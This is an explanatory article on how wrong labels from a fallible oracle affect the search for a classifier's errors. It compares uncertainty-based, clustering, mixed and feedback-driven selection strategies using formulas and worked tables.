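# How Wrong Labels Affect the Search for a Model's Errors: Sample-Selection Strategies Compared

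## Searching for a model's errors with a limited number of labels

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or "fracture" or "no fracture" for an X-ray. Classifiers make mistakes, and the people responsible for one want to know where it makes them before others rely on it. Test inputs are usually plentiful, but correct answers are scarce because each one takes an expert's time. In an audit, the model stays fixed while the auditor gets labels for a limited number of inputs and looks for those the model got wrong.

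Suppose an auditor is looking for errors in a classifier that sorts readers' comments on a website as harmless, insult or threat. The auditor has a pool of 10,000 unlabelled comments and a budget of 500 labels. The labels come from an oracle, the field's term for any source of labels, such as an expert, a crowd worker or an automated judge. This oracle is sometimes wrong. The model misclassifies 1,000 of the 10,000 comments, but the auditor does not know that number. Published experiments run at a similar scale. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 selection methods on pools of 5,614 to 25,000 inputs, with budgets of 50 to 200 labels.

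*Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) sets out the search as a short loop. Take the input that ranks highest among those not yet labelled, ask the oracle for its label, record an error if the label differs from the model's prediction, and stop when the budget runs out. Strategies differ mainly in the ranking. Nothing in the loop compares the prediction with the truth, though, only with the oracle's label, so a fallible oracle produces four outcomes. Suppose the 500 selected comments include 100 on which the model is really wrong, and the counts come out like this:

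| | Oracle's label differs from the prediction | Oracle's label matches the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Model really wrong (100) | real error reported: 90 | real error hidden: 10 |
| Model really right (400) | false error reported: 40 | correct prediction confirmed: 360 |

A wrong label hides an error only when it matches the model's wrong prediction, as it always does with two classes. With three, the model may classify an insult as harmless while the oracle labels it a threat. The search still reports the error, but with the wrong correction.

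The table gives three measures. Error density is the share of selected items on which the model is really wrong, here 100 of 500, or 20%, twice what a random draw would give. The detection rate is the share of all the model's real errors in the pool that the audit finds, here 90 of 1,000, or 9%. It could not exceed 50% here, because the audit can find at most 500 errors with 500 labels. The false-detection share is the share of reported errors that are not real, here 40 of 130, or about 31%.

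That last figure is easily confused with the false-positive rate, which has the same numerator but divides by all the correct predictions examined (40 of 400, or 10%). A developer working through the 130 reports cares about the 31%, because the false-positive rate could still be 10% if the selection contained no real errors and every report were false. Computing any of these figures exactly requires the true labels, which an auditor in the field doesn't have. Experimenters can compute them by starting with labels they trust and corrupting some on purpose.

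Counting individual errors also doesn't show how many causes they have, since ninety errors could come from ninety causes or from two. Zhang and colleagues therefore also counted clusters of similar inputs on which the model goes wrong, treating each cluster as one fault. To test this approach, they retrained models on most of one cluster. For handwritten digits, accuracy rose by an average of 67% on the rest of that cluster and by 21% on the other clusters. This supports treating clusters as distinct faults, although the gain on other clusters suggests that the faults are not entirely separate.

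### Ways of choosing the inputs

Random selection is the baseline. In the example, it yields about 50 real errors among the 500 comments, and no property of the model or the pool can bias the selection.

Uncertainty-based selection uses the model's own output. A classifier typically gives a probability to each class and predicts the class with the highest. Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, define the three usual rules. Least confidence takes the inputs whose top probability is lowest. Margin takes those with the smallest gap between the top two probabilities. Entropy takes those with the largest value of Σ p ln(1/p), a sum over all classes that is highest when the probabilities are equal. The rules can disagree completely, as three invented comments show:

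| Comment | Harmless | Insult | Threat | Top probability | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 | **0.01** | 0.74 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.12 | **0.48** | 0.08 | 0.97 |
| C | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.28 | **1.03** |

Least confidence ranks B first, margin ranks A first, and entropy ranks C first. Margin responds to confusion between two classes, while entropy responds to confusion among all of them. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) illustrates this difference with heat maps of a three-label problem.

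Rules that select the least confident predictions are useful for an audit because those predictions are usually wrong more often than confident ones. But a model can also be confidently wrong, and these rules reach such errors last. The errors they do find may also be unsurprising. If a model's probabilities are accurate, 100 predictions made at 70% confidence should contain about 30 errors, so finding 30 reveals little. *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* (2021) therefore scores a search by the errors it finds relative to the number expected from the model's confidence, and considers only predictions above 65% confidence. Ash and colleagues also point out that the least certain inputs can be near-copies of one another, which makes much of a batch redundant.

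Clustering-based selection spreads the labels across groups of similar inputs. It starts from an embedding, which represents each input as a list of numbers so that similar inputs lie close together. The k-means algorithm divides the pool into k groups, each gathered around its average, and the auditor labels one or a few inputs per group. *Active Learning on a Budget* (Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall, 2022) introduced TypiClust, which forms one group for each label to be collected and selects the input in the densest part of each group. *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sener and Savarese, 2017) uses core-set selection, which forms groups indirectly by choosing inputs so that the largest distance from any input to its nearest chosen one is as small as possible. In practice, a greedy routine repeatedly adds the input furthest from all those already chosen.

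With few labels, core-set picks only outliers. *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens* (Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues, 2022) shows this in a plot of five choices from 600 points. The paper's coverage-based alternative, ProbCover, does not require every input to be covered. It draws a ball of fixed radius around every input, picks the input whose ball contains the most inputs not yet covered, marks those as covered, and repeats. A larger ball covers more of the pool but is more likely to mix inputs with different true labels, so ProbCover uses the largest radius at which an estimated 95% of balls contain a single class. The method relies on one label being informative about a whole neighbourhood, which is risky when the label is wrong.

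For an audit, both families offer some protection against missing an entire error cluster, but they use many labels in regions where the model does well.

Mixtures aim for both uncertainty and spread. BADGE, proposed by Ash and colleagues, represents each input by the gradient for the model's last layer, which is the change that training would make to that layer if the model's own prediction were the right label. The gradient is longer when the prediction is less certain. The probabilities contribute a factor of 0.70 to its length for comment A above, but only 0.02 for a comment with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. BADGE then draws inputs one at a time, with probability proportional to the squared distance between an input's gradient and the nearest gradient already drawn. It rarely draws inputs with confident predictions, because their gradients are all near zero, or near-copies of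 inputs already chosen.

When the model is fixed, all these methods can choose the full list of 500 in advance. Feedback-driven selection instead uses earlier answers to choose what to label next. A simple version labels the neighbours of each reported error. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) used a more formal version, Thompson sampling, to look for failures of a language-model agent on 70 airline customer-service tasks. The procedure keeps a probability distribution over each task's failure rate. At every step it draws one value from each distribution, multiplies it by a score for how much a failure would matter, runs the task with the highest product, and updates that task's distribution with the outcome. With 50 runs it found 86% of the impact-weighted failures that a perfect chooser could have found, compared with 25% when the runs were spread evenly.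 A simpler rule, which mostly reran the task with the highest product of impact and observed failure rate, reached 82%, so most of the gain came from using outcomes and impact rather than from Thompson sampling specifically. The experiment treated every recorded outcome as correct, but a wrong outcome would have changed both the failure count and the choice of which task to run next.

No family of strategies is best on every dataset. In *Soft Strategy Selection for Batch-Mode Active Learning*, Gupta and Lopez (2026) found that ProbCover was the best single strategy and core-set the worst on a standard set of small photographs, but found the reverse on a set of diamond prices.

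### Kinds of wrong label

Label noise means wrong answers from the oracle, and the noise rate is the share of answers that are wrong. Two oracles with the same noise rate can harm the search quite differently, depending on which items they mislabel.

Under uniform noise, every item has the same chance of a wrong label. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) defines it as noise that keeps the true label with probability 1 − δ and replaces it with each of the other K − 1 classes with probability δ/(K − 1). With three classes and δ = 0.2, an insult is labelled "harmless" one time in ten and "threat" one time in ten. Uniform noise is easy to simulate, which partly explains its popularity. *DQS* (2025), a study of anomaly detection with ten queries to an expert, simulated the expert's mistakes by flipping true labels with a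 probability of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3.

With class-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label depends on the true class. For example, moderators might label a third of insults as harmless yet almost never miss a threat. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) traces such noise to similarity between classes. Models tend to confuse similar classes too, and when the oracle and the model confuse the same classes, the oracle's wrong labels will tend to match the model's wrong predictions and hide those errors.

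Under difficulty-dependent noise, hard items are more likely to get wrong labels. For example, a blurry X-ray is more likely to be mislabeled than a clear one, even when both show the same fracture. This is a type of instance-dependent noise, in which the chance of a wrong label may depend on anything about the item. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026) uses a narrower form in its experiments, where the chance of a flip follows a fixed rule based on the item's difficulty and always stays below one half. This kind of noise matters especially in an audit because the items that people find hard are often the ones that uncertainty-based selection sends them to label.

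There is evidence that human mistakes do concentrate in this way. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) analysed 500 items on which four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another. Counting any departure from the consensus as an error, they found that ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of a wrong label. In their fitted model, the probability of an error rises from about 6% for unambiguous items to roughly a third for ambiguous ones. This estimate is probably too high, because the researchers identified ambiguous items from the annotations themselves, which builds in part of the link.

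In the same study, the annotators reviewed their own labels and explanations two months later. Chew and colleagues then repeated the analysis, counting as errors only the labels that the annotators themselves rejected. The odds of error were now lower for ambiguous items, at about 0.7 times those for other items. Many of the apparent errors on ambiguous items were therefore different readings that the annotators stood by.

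In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) distinguish annotation errors from reasonable disagreement. Errors have invalid causes, such as carelessness or a misread instruction. Reasonable disagreement comes from ambiguity or differing values, and better training will not remove it. The paper cites an analysis of two datasets of human preferences between AI responses, in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of examples and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of the disagreements.

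On the website, half of careful readers might call the comment "You're being ridiculous" an insult and half might call it harmless. Neither prediction would then be a mistake, and whether the audit reports an error would depend on who labeled the comment. Uncertainty-based selection may favor such comments. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) observe in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* that high entropy can be a property of the task itself, in which case it is a poor guide to what the model has yet to learn. Most experiments on label noise assume that each item has exactly one right label, so their false-detection shares have a clear meaning only where that assumption is acceptable.

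### Audits and active learning

Much of the evidence on selection under label noise comes from active learning, which chooses items to label in order to train a better model. Gruber and colleagues describe its cycle: train the model on the labels so far, use a selection rule to pick new items, send them to the oracle, and repeat until the budget runs out or the model is good enough. Success is measured by accuracy on new data, and the errors found along the way are of no special interest.

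Active search is closer to an audit. *Nonmyopic Multifidelity Active Search* (2021) defines it as searching for the rare, valuable members of a finite pool, with an expensive oracle and a fixed number of queries. An audit fits that definition if the valuable members are the inputs the model gets wrong. Finding targets can require different items than training a model does. *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts* (2020) adds a rule for active search that selects the items most likely to be targets, whereas a model in training may gain more from items it cannot yet classify.

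Wrong labels also do more harm in active learning than in an audit that ranks comments by a fixed model's confidence. In the audit, a wrong label affects one result, and the other 499 comments stay the same. In active learning, the wrong label enters the training set and changes the retrained model's confidences, which determine the next batch, so uncertainty-based selection becomes feedback-driven. TypiClust and ProbCover are less affected because they select comments using an embedding learned without labels. Wrong labels can still damage the final model, but they don't change the embedding.

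Active-learning findings on how often a strategy selects items that the oracle mislabels are directly relevant to an audit. The final accuracy of a retrained model is much weaker evidence, because it mixes the effect of noise on selection with its effect on training. The well-known failure of uncertainty-based selection at very small budgets may not occur in an audit. Hacohen and colleagues note that researchers often attribute this failure to networks' poor estimates of their own uncertainty after training on few labels, and an audited model has normally finished its training. The evidence from active learning is also limited, since *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (2025) repeats an earlier observation that researchers have rarely studied label noise in that field.

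## How wrong labels change the number of true and false errors found

In the comment audit, the oracle's mistakes hid 10 real errors and added 40 false ones. Both counts follow from the budget B, the error density p of the selected items and the noise rate q among them. The formulas and worked examples are original to this section unless a source is named.

Suppose the model only sorts comments into harmless and abusive, and the oracle's error rate q is the same whether the model is right or wrong. The selection contains Bp real errors. With two classes, the audit misses a real error exactly when its label is wrong, so it finds Bp(1 − q) of them. The other B(1 − p) predictions are right, but each wrong label on one of them creates a false error, so the audit also reports B(1 − p)q false errors. With B = 500, p = 0.20 and q = 0.10, the audit reports 90 real errors and 40 false ones, as before.

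Dividing the second count by the first gives the odds that a report is false rather than true:

[q/(1 − q)] / [p/(1 − p)]

The budget cancels out, so buying more labels of the same kind leaves the proportion of false reports unchanged. When q equals p, half the reports are false. The table gives the false-detection share for other combinations:

| Noise rate | Error density 30% | Error density 10% | Error density 2% |
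|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 8% | 33% |
| 5% | 11% | 32% | 72% |
| 10% | 21% | 50% | 84% |
| 20% | 37% | 69% | 92% |

If an oracle is right 95% of the time and only 2% of the selected items are errors, 72% of the errors it reports are false. This share rises as the model makes fewer errors, so better models are harder to audit. Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, note that labels from users or outside adjudicators are wrong more often than the best spam filters. If the label mistakes are independent of the filter's mistakes, most of the errors found in such a filter using these labels are false.

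The false-detection share can also differ between kinds of report within one audit. A worked example in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* has 1,000 cases, of which 100 are truly positive. The classifier is right 80% of the time, the reference labels are right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Comparing the two produces 90 apparent misses, of which 72 are false, and 170 apparent false alarms, of which only 8 are false. This difference follows from the formula, because only 20 of the 740 negative predictions are errors, while 180 of the 260 positive predictions are. Pooling all 260 reports gives a false-detection share of 31%, which is far from both the 80% for apparent misses and the 5% for apparent false alarms.

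The share of a model's apparent errors that are false can be very high. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed 250 questions from four benchmarks on which automatic marking had rejected every attempt by the language model GPT-5.6-Sol. They attributed only 12 of these failures to the model. The rest came from faulty questions or reference answers, or from marking that rejected a correct answer. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that benchmark errors caused between 0% and 93% of models' apparent errors, depending on the dataset.

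Requiring a failure on every attempt probably raised the share in the physics audit. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, studied the same effect on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that people have relabelled twice. By one relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Among the images that one standard classifier apparently got wrong, the figure was 28%, and among those that all 66 classifiers apparently got wrong, it was 61%. Adding classifiers removes correctly labelled images faster than mislabelled ones, because a difficult image usually defeats only some classifiers, while a wrong label can count against all of them. An auditor who keeps only the most persistent errors may therefore be collecting the oracle's mistakes. (A wrong label and a wrong prediction can coincide on the same image, so these percentages are upper limits on the false-detection share.)

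Let r be the chance that a wrong label matches the model's wrong prediction and so hides the error. The audit reports Bp(1 − qr) real errors, while the number of false errors, B(1 − p)q, does not depend on r. With two classes, r is 1. With uniform noise over K classes, r = 1/(K − 1), so with ten classes and 10% noise, wrong labels hide about 1% of the real errors, compared with 10% for two classes.

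Language models used as oracles are unlikely to have such a low r. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

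### Why uniform noise keeps fixed lists in order

Suppose uncertainty-based selection produces a list of 500 comments with an error density of 0.30, and clustering-based selection produces one with a density of 0.10. A perfect oracle would find 150 errors in the first list and 50 in the second. Two-class uniform noise with q = 0.10 changes the counts as follows:

| Selection | Real errors reported | False errors reported | False-detection share |
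|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty-based | 135 | 35 | 21% |
| Clustering-based | 45 | 45 | 50% |

Each list keeps 90% of its true detections, so the first still finds three times as many. For any set of fixed lists, uniform noise multiplies each list's expected number of true detections by the same factor (1 − q with two classes, 1 − q/(K − 1) with K classes), so it cannot change which list is expected to find the most.

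The argument holds only for lists that do not depend on the oracle. Ranking inputs by a fixed model's confidence uses only the model's output, and grouping similar inputs uses only the inputs, so the oracle's wrong answers cannot affect the selection.

An auditor in the field can count only reported errors, not true detections, but the expected order of the lists by reported errors also stays the same. Adding the two formulas gives a reported share of q + p(1 − 2q), which rises with p as long as the oracle is right more than half the time. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives the same expression in a proof, originally from 1988, that uniform noise preserves the order of classifiers by their error rates. Here p is a list's error density instead of a classifier's error rate.

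Label noise at rate q multiplies the gap between two lists' reported shares by 1 − 2q, so the number of labels needed to detect that gap reliably grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2q)². That is about 1.6 times as many labels at 10% noise, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%.

When two lists contain similar numbers of real errors, the auditor can therefore rank them wrongly by chance, even though the expected order is right. For example, if two lists of 500 comments have none in common and contain 60 and 50 real errors, an oracle with 20% noise yields an average of 48 true detections from the first and 40 from the second. The second list yields more true detections only about 2% of the time. But reports also include false detections, so the expected totals are 136 and 130, and the second list produces more reports about 30% of the time.

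The guarantees are weaker for other kinds of noise. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) considers noise in which each class keeps its correct label more often than it receives any particular wrong one. Under such noise, a perfect classifier still has the highest expected accuracy against the noisy labels, but the result does not guarantee that imperfect classifiers stay in the correct order. It also would not guarantee the correct order of two lists with different mixes of classes. For example, if moderators often mislabel insults but almost never threats, a list full of insults loses more of its true detections than a list full of threats.

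### When hard items get more of the wrong labels

The argument fails under difficulty-dependent noise because the lists then have different noise rates. Suppose the uncertainty-based list has a density of 0.15 and the clustering-based list 0.10, again with two classes and 500 labels each. The uncertainty-based list contains more hard comments, so the oracle mislabels a fraction 4η of it, compared with η of the clustering-based list.

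| η | Uncertainty-based: real | Uncertainty-based: false | Clustering-based: real | Clustering-based: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 63 | 68 | 48 | 18 |
| 0.10 | 45 | 170 | 45 | 45 |
| 0.12 | 39 | 204 | 44 | 54 |

At η = 0.10, both lists contain 45 real errors, but the uncertainty-based list also contains 170 false ones, compared with only 45 in the clustering-based list. Above η = 0.10, the clustering-based list also contains more real errors than the uncertainty-based list.

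In general, let p₁ and q₁ be the density and noise rate of the denser list, and p₂ and q₂ those of the other. The other list finds more real errors when

(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₂) < p₂/p₁.

If the denser list has m times the noise of the other, the two lists tie when η = (p₁ − p₂)/(mp₁ − p₂). In the example, this is 0.05/0.50, or 0.10.

This reversal cannot happen if the denser list has at least twice the density of the other and a noise rate below one half, because it then keeps more than half of its errors and the other list has at most half as many to find. Extra classes also raise the noise rate at which the lists tie, since qr replaces q. With three classes and wrong labels spread evenly between the two wrong options, the tie in the example moves to η = 0.20, at which point the oracle would mislabel 80% of the uncertainty-based list. A reversal in true detections is therefore mainly a risk with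 two classes, or with an oracle that tends to give the same wrong labels as the model.

The false-detection share can favour clustering much sooner. It does so whenever the odds of a wrong label differ between the lists by a larger factor than the odds of a model error:

[q₁/(1 − q₁)] / [q₂/(1 − q₂)] > [p₁/(1 − p₁)] / [p₂/(1 − p₂)]

In the example, the odds of a model error differ between the two strategies by a factor of about 1.6, and the odds of a wrong label differ by a factor of at least 4. Clustering therefore has the lower false-detection share at every noise rate above zero. At η = 0.04, the uncertainty-based list still finds 15 more real errors than clustering, but 52% of its reports are false, compared with 27% for clustering.

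A fourfold difference between the lists' noise rates may be unrealistically large. Chew and colleagues divide labelling error into three parts: the difficulty of the item, lasting traits of the annotator such as expertise, and passing conditions such as tiredness. If the auditor assigns comments to annotators at random, only the first part should differ systematically between lists. Suppose the oracle mislabels 6% of clear comments and 33% of ambiguous ones, and ambiguous comments make up 80% of the uncertainty-based list and 20% of the clustering-based one. The lists' noise rates are then about 28% and 11%, which differ by a factor of about 2.4 rather than four because each list contains both kinds of comment. With the densities above, uncertainty-based selection still finds more real errors than clustering-based selection (54 against 44), but its false-detection share is also higher (68%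 against 54%).

An oracle's overall noise rate does not reveal this difference. The simulation in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* keeps the average noise rate fixed while moving wrong labels towards hard items. Each item's chance of a flipped label is the average rate plus a slope times how far the item's difficulty exceeds the pool's mean. For a pool with a mean difficulty of 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, and an average noise rate of 10%, the paper's rule gives a slope of 0.36. A list with a mean difficulty of 0.75 then has a noise rate of 28%, while a list of average difficulty stays at 10%.

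However, items that are hard for the model may not be hard for the oracle. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023) notes that low confidence may reflect a model's limits, such as a failure to use context that a person would understand immediately. Selecting those items would raise the error density without raising the noise, which is the best case for uncertainty-based selection.

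When the oracle is a language model, the link between difficulty and mistakes can be weak. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) examined whether models disagreed more with human labels on items they rated as more difficult. Error rose steadily with rated difficulty for six of seven models, but the correlations were only 0.18 to 0.31, perhaps partly because the models rated nearly everything as easy.

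*Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* notes that hard items tend to lie close together in an embedding and form regions where wrong labels are common. A clustering strategy that spreads its labels over the clusters will still put some of them in those regions.

### Feedback, clusters and the cost of false reports

Even uniform noise can change the ranking of strategies when the oracle's answers affect which samples are labelled next. Suppose an auditor labels the neighbours of each reported error, and half the comments near a real error are also errors, compared with one in ten elsewhere. With a perfect oracle, 50% of these follow-up comments are errors. If 10% of the first-round comments are errors and the oracle mislabels 10% of comments, half of the reported errors are false, and the share of errors among the follow-ups falls to 30%. A fixed list in which 40% of comments are errors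 would therefore rank below the follow-ups with a perfect oracle but above them with the noisy one.

Rules that require several neighbouring errors have a similar effect. Suppose an auditor reports an error cluster only after finding three errors in it. One fixed list contains three real errors from each of 20 clusters, and another contains six from each of 16. With a perfect oracle, the auditor confirms 20 clusters from the first list and 16 from the second. With two classes and 10% uniform noise, a cluster with three real errors is confirmed only if all three labels are correct, which has a probability of 0.9³, or 73%. A cluster with six almost always has at least three labelled correctly. Leaving aside false reports, which could also complete a cluster, the auditor now confirms about 15 clusters from the first list and still confirms 16 from the second. Although the lists are fixed and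 the noise is uniform, the first list loses more clusters because a single wrong label can leave a cluster short of three errors.

If each false report carries a penalty of c times the value of a real error, the net value of a list is B[p(1 − q) − c(1 − p)q]. When two lists have the same length and noise rate, the denser list has the higher net value whatever the penalty, although the penalty can make both audits worthless. When hard items attract more noise, the penalty makes the order reverse at a lower noise rate. In the example with noise rates of 4η and η, a penalty of half the value of a real error lowers the η at which the lists tie from 0.10 to just under 0.03.

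### Mistakes that the oracle and the model share

All the counts so far assume that, within a list, the oracle is equally likely to be wrong whether the model is right or wrong. To drop this independence assumption in the two-class case, let s be the share of selected items on which the model and the oracle are both wrong. The audit then finds B(p − s) real errors and B(q − s) false ones. Independence means s = pq.

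Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the standard formula for this overlap in their study of pairs of language models that judge the same claims:

s = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p))√(q(1 − q))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two sets of mistakes. The overlap can never exceed the smaller of p and q. In the paper's experiments on false claims, the correlation between two models' text answers averaged about 0.25. Applied to the original comment audit, with p = 0.20 and q = 0.10, the formula gives:

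| Relation between the mistakes | Errors hidden | Real errors reported | False errors reported | False-detection share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 90 | 40 | 31% |
| Correlation of 0.25 | 25 | 75 | 25 | 25% |
| Greatest possible overlap | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0% |

Each additional shared mistake removes one real error and one false error from the reports. The auditor sees fewer reports, and a larger proportion of them are confirmed on review, so the audit looks better even though it misses more real errors. In the last row, every report is correct, but half of the selected errors go unreported.

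The same problem arises when doctors check a new medical test against an imperfect older one. In a constructed example from *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, the new test detects 80% of infected patients and the older one 50%. If their mistakes are independent, the comparison gives the correct figure of 80%. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.4 among infected patients, the new test appears to detect 96%. The new test misses 20 of every 100 infected patients, and an audit against the older test would find ten of those misses if the mistakes are independent but only two if they are correlated.

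Shared mistakes are common in real data. On ImageNet, the median classifier in Guo's study contradicted only 53% of the wrong labels. On the other 47%, it predicted the same wrong class as the label, which would almost never happen with 1,000 classes if the mistakes were independent. Many of the classifiers had trained on ImageNet labels, so they may have learned to make the same mistakes as the labellers.

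*RePOPE* (2025) found that wrong labels can both hide real errors and create false ones in a test that asks whether an object appears in a picture. On one subset, correcting the labels almost doubled the number of falsely recognised objects for most models, so the old labels had hidden about half of those errors. On another subset the number fell, most likely because many of the objects labelled as absent were in the pictures.

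Automated judges that mark a model's answers as right or wrong may also miss errors more often than they report false ones. For the three best judges in *SLMJury* (2026), 60% to 65% of mistakes were wrong answers marked as right. If a judge's mistakes were independent of the model's, that percentage would equal the percentage of judged answers that are wrong, which is only 20% in the comment audit.

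Some overlap arises because the same items are hard for both the model and the labelers. Suppose half of the 500 comments are hard, with 30% model errors and 18% wrong labels, and half are easy, with 10% and 2%. The overall rates are still 20% and 10%. Even if the mistakes are independent within each half, the audit yields 86 real errors and 36 false ones, instead of 90 and 40.

That is a small change, and difficulty seems to explain little of the dependence between language models' errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models judge how pairs of sentences relate, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones, and the panel was 22 percentage points less accurate than independent voters with the same individual error rates would have been. Shared difficulty, measured by how much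 people disagreed, accounted for only about 7% of that shortfall. Asking more models for a label therefore helps much less to expose shared mistakes than one would expect from the number of models.

An auditor who knows the oracle's noise rate but not the overlap can still put bounds on the true error density. With two classes, the reported share is p + q − 2s, so the true error density lies within q of it. In the comment audit, with 130 reports from 500 labels and a noise rate of 10%, the selection could contain 80 to 180 real errors. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, also derived upper and lower bounds on a classifier's true error rate for cases where its mistakes and the labeller's are not independent. Trusted labels for the reported items can narrow the range. If they show that 40 of the 130 reports are false, then about 10 of the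 roughly 50 wrong labels implied by the noise rate must have hidden real errors. An auditor who does not know the noise rate also has to check some of the items on which the oracle and the model agree, because every hidden error is among them.

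## Comparisons in which every label is correct

The calculations so far assume an error density for each list. Only experiments can show what density a strategy actually reaches, and the easiest to interpret use an oracle that never makes a mistake. In the experiments below, the oracle returns the dataset's own label, which the researchers treat as correct. The results therefore show how each strategy performs without label noise. They also depend on how success is measured, because a search that finds the most errors may keep finding the same few kinds.

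### Errors made with high confidence

With a small budget, uncertainty-based selection never reaches the model's confident errors. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) proposed the first algorithm for finding them. Its example is a classifier trained only on black dogs and white or brown cats. Colour alone separates those two classes, so the classifier may rely on it and label a white dog as a cat with high confidence.

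The algorithm searches only predictions of one chosen class, such as "cat", made with more than 65% confidence. It first groups predictions with similar features and confidence, then treats the choice of group as a bandit problem. In a bandit problem, a gambler must divide plays between the slot machine that has paid best and those that have had few tries. Here each group is a machine, and each error found is a payout of 1, minus a small charge for the cost of the label.

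The search begins with one random query in each group. After that, it always queries the group with the highest value of

average payout so far + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

where n is the total number of queries and nᵢ the number in that group. The second term favours groups with few queries. Suppose group A has yielded 5 errors in 10 queries and group B none in 2. Ignoring label costs, the values are 1.20 for A and 1.58 for B, so the search tries B again. After two more fruitless queries there, A leads by 1.23 to 1.15, and the search returns to A.

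Lakkaraju and colleagues adjust this standard rule because a group runs out of errors as the search finds them. They weight each past outcome by the number of inputs now left in the group, divided by the number left when the search observed that outcome. An error found when 100 inputs remained counts half as much once only 50 remain.

On photographs of cats and dogs, when 20% of the confident predictions could be checked, the method did better than random selection, than choosing the least confident of these predictions, and than choosing the inputs least like the training data. It rarely queried a group of white cats, which had appeared in the classifier's training data, and often returned to groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs. The method works only if confident errors cluster and the clusters can be identified from the available features. Otherwise, as Lakkaraju and colleagues point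 out, no algorithm can beat a blind search.

### What a second, similar error is worth

The bandit receives the same reward for the hundredth misclassified white dog as for the first. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, object that this rewards finding the same error repeatedly. When they applied an ideal bandit policy to photographs, the first five errors it found were mostly tabby cats near a cage, misclassified as dogs. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the errors show how far a blind spot extends, or whether they lie in a crowded region or are outliers.

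Their alternative scores the whole set of errors found. For each input x in the pool, it multiplies the model's confidence c(x) by the similarity between x and the nearest error found, and then adds up the results:

U = Σ c(x) · max sim(x, e)

The maximum runs over the errors e found so far, and the similarity falls from 1 towards 0 with distance. Suppose a model misclassifies two groups of ten comments, all with confidence 0.9, and the similarity is 0.8 within a group and 0 between groups. The first error found adds 0.9 × (1 + 9 × 0.8) = 7.38. A second error from the same group adds only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, while one from the other group adds another 7.38. The bandit's count rises by 1 in both cases. The larger reward is a drawback when the oracle can be wrong, because a false error would earn the same 7.38 and steer the search away from a region where it has found no real errors.

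Bansal and Weld pair this score with a greedy search. At each step, it picks the input with the highest expected gain, which is the estimated chance of an error times the coverage that the error would add. This chance is first estimated from the classifier's confidence, then moves towards the error rate observed in the input's cluster. On four datasets, the greedy search achieved 24% to 46% more coverage than the bandit, and on average 61% of what a greedy search with full knowledge of the errors would achieve. Unsurprisingly, taking the least confident predictions also beat the bandit on this score, since the bandit is designed for a different goal.

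*Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* later compared five searches, including the bandit and the greedy search, and found that all of them spread their queries about equally widely. *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* infers from this that a reward for diversity may matter little in practice, which would weaken the objection. But the measure was the average distance from each input in the pool to the nearest queried one, whether or not the query revealed an error, so a search could query widely and still find most of its errors in one place. A search must divide its labels between returning to a productive group and looking for new ones, and a 2023 method balances the two explicitly.

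### Errors beyond what confidence predicts

Even above a confidence threshold, some errors are to be expected. The standardized discovery ratio, which Maurer and Bennette introduced in 2019, is the formula behind the earlier comparison of errors found with errors expected:

errors found / Σ(1 − confidence)

Suppose one search labels 50 predictions made at 70% confidence and finds 16 errors. If the model's confidence were accurate, we would expect 15, so the ratio of actual to expected errors is 1.07. Another search labels 50 predictions made at 95% confidence and finds 6 errors when we would expect 2.5, a ratio of 2.4. The second search reveals more about where the model is overconfident, even though it finds fewer errors.

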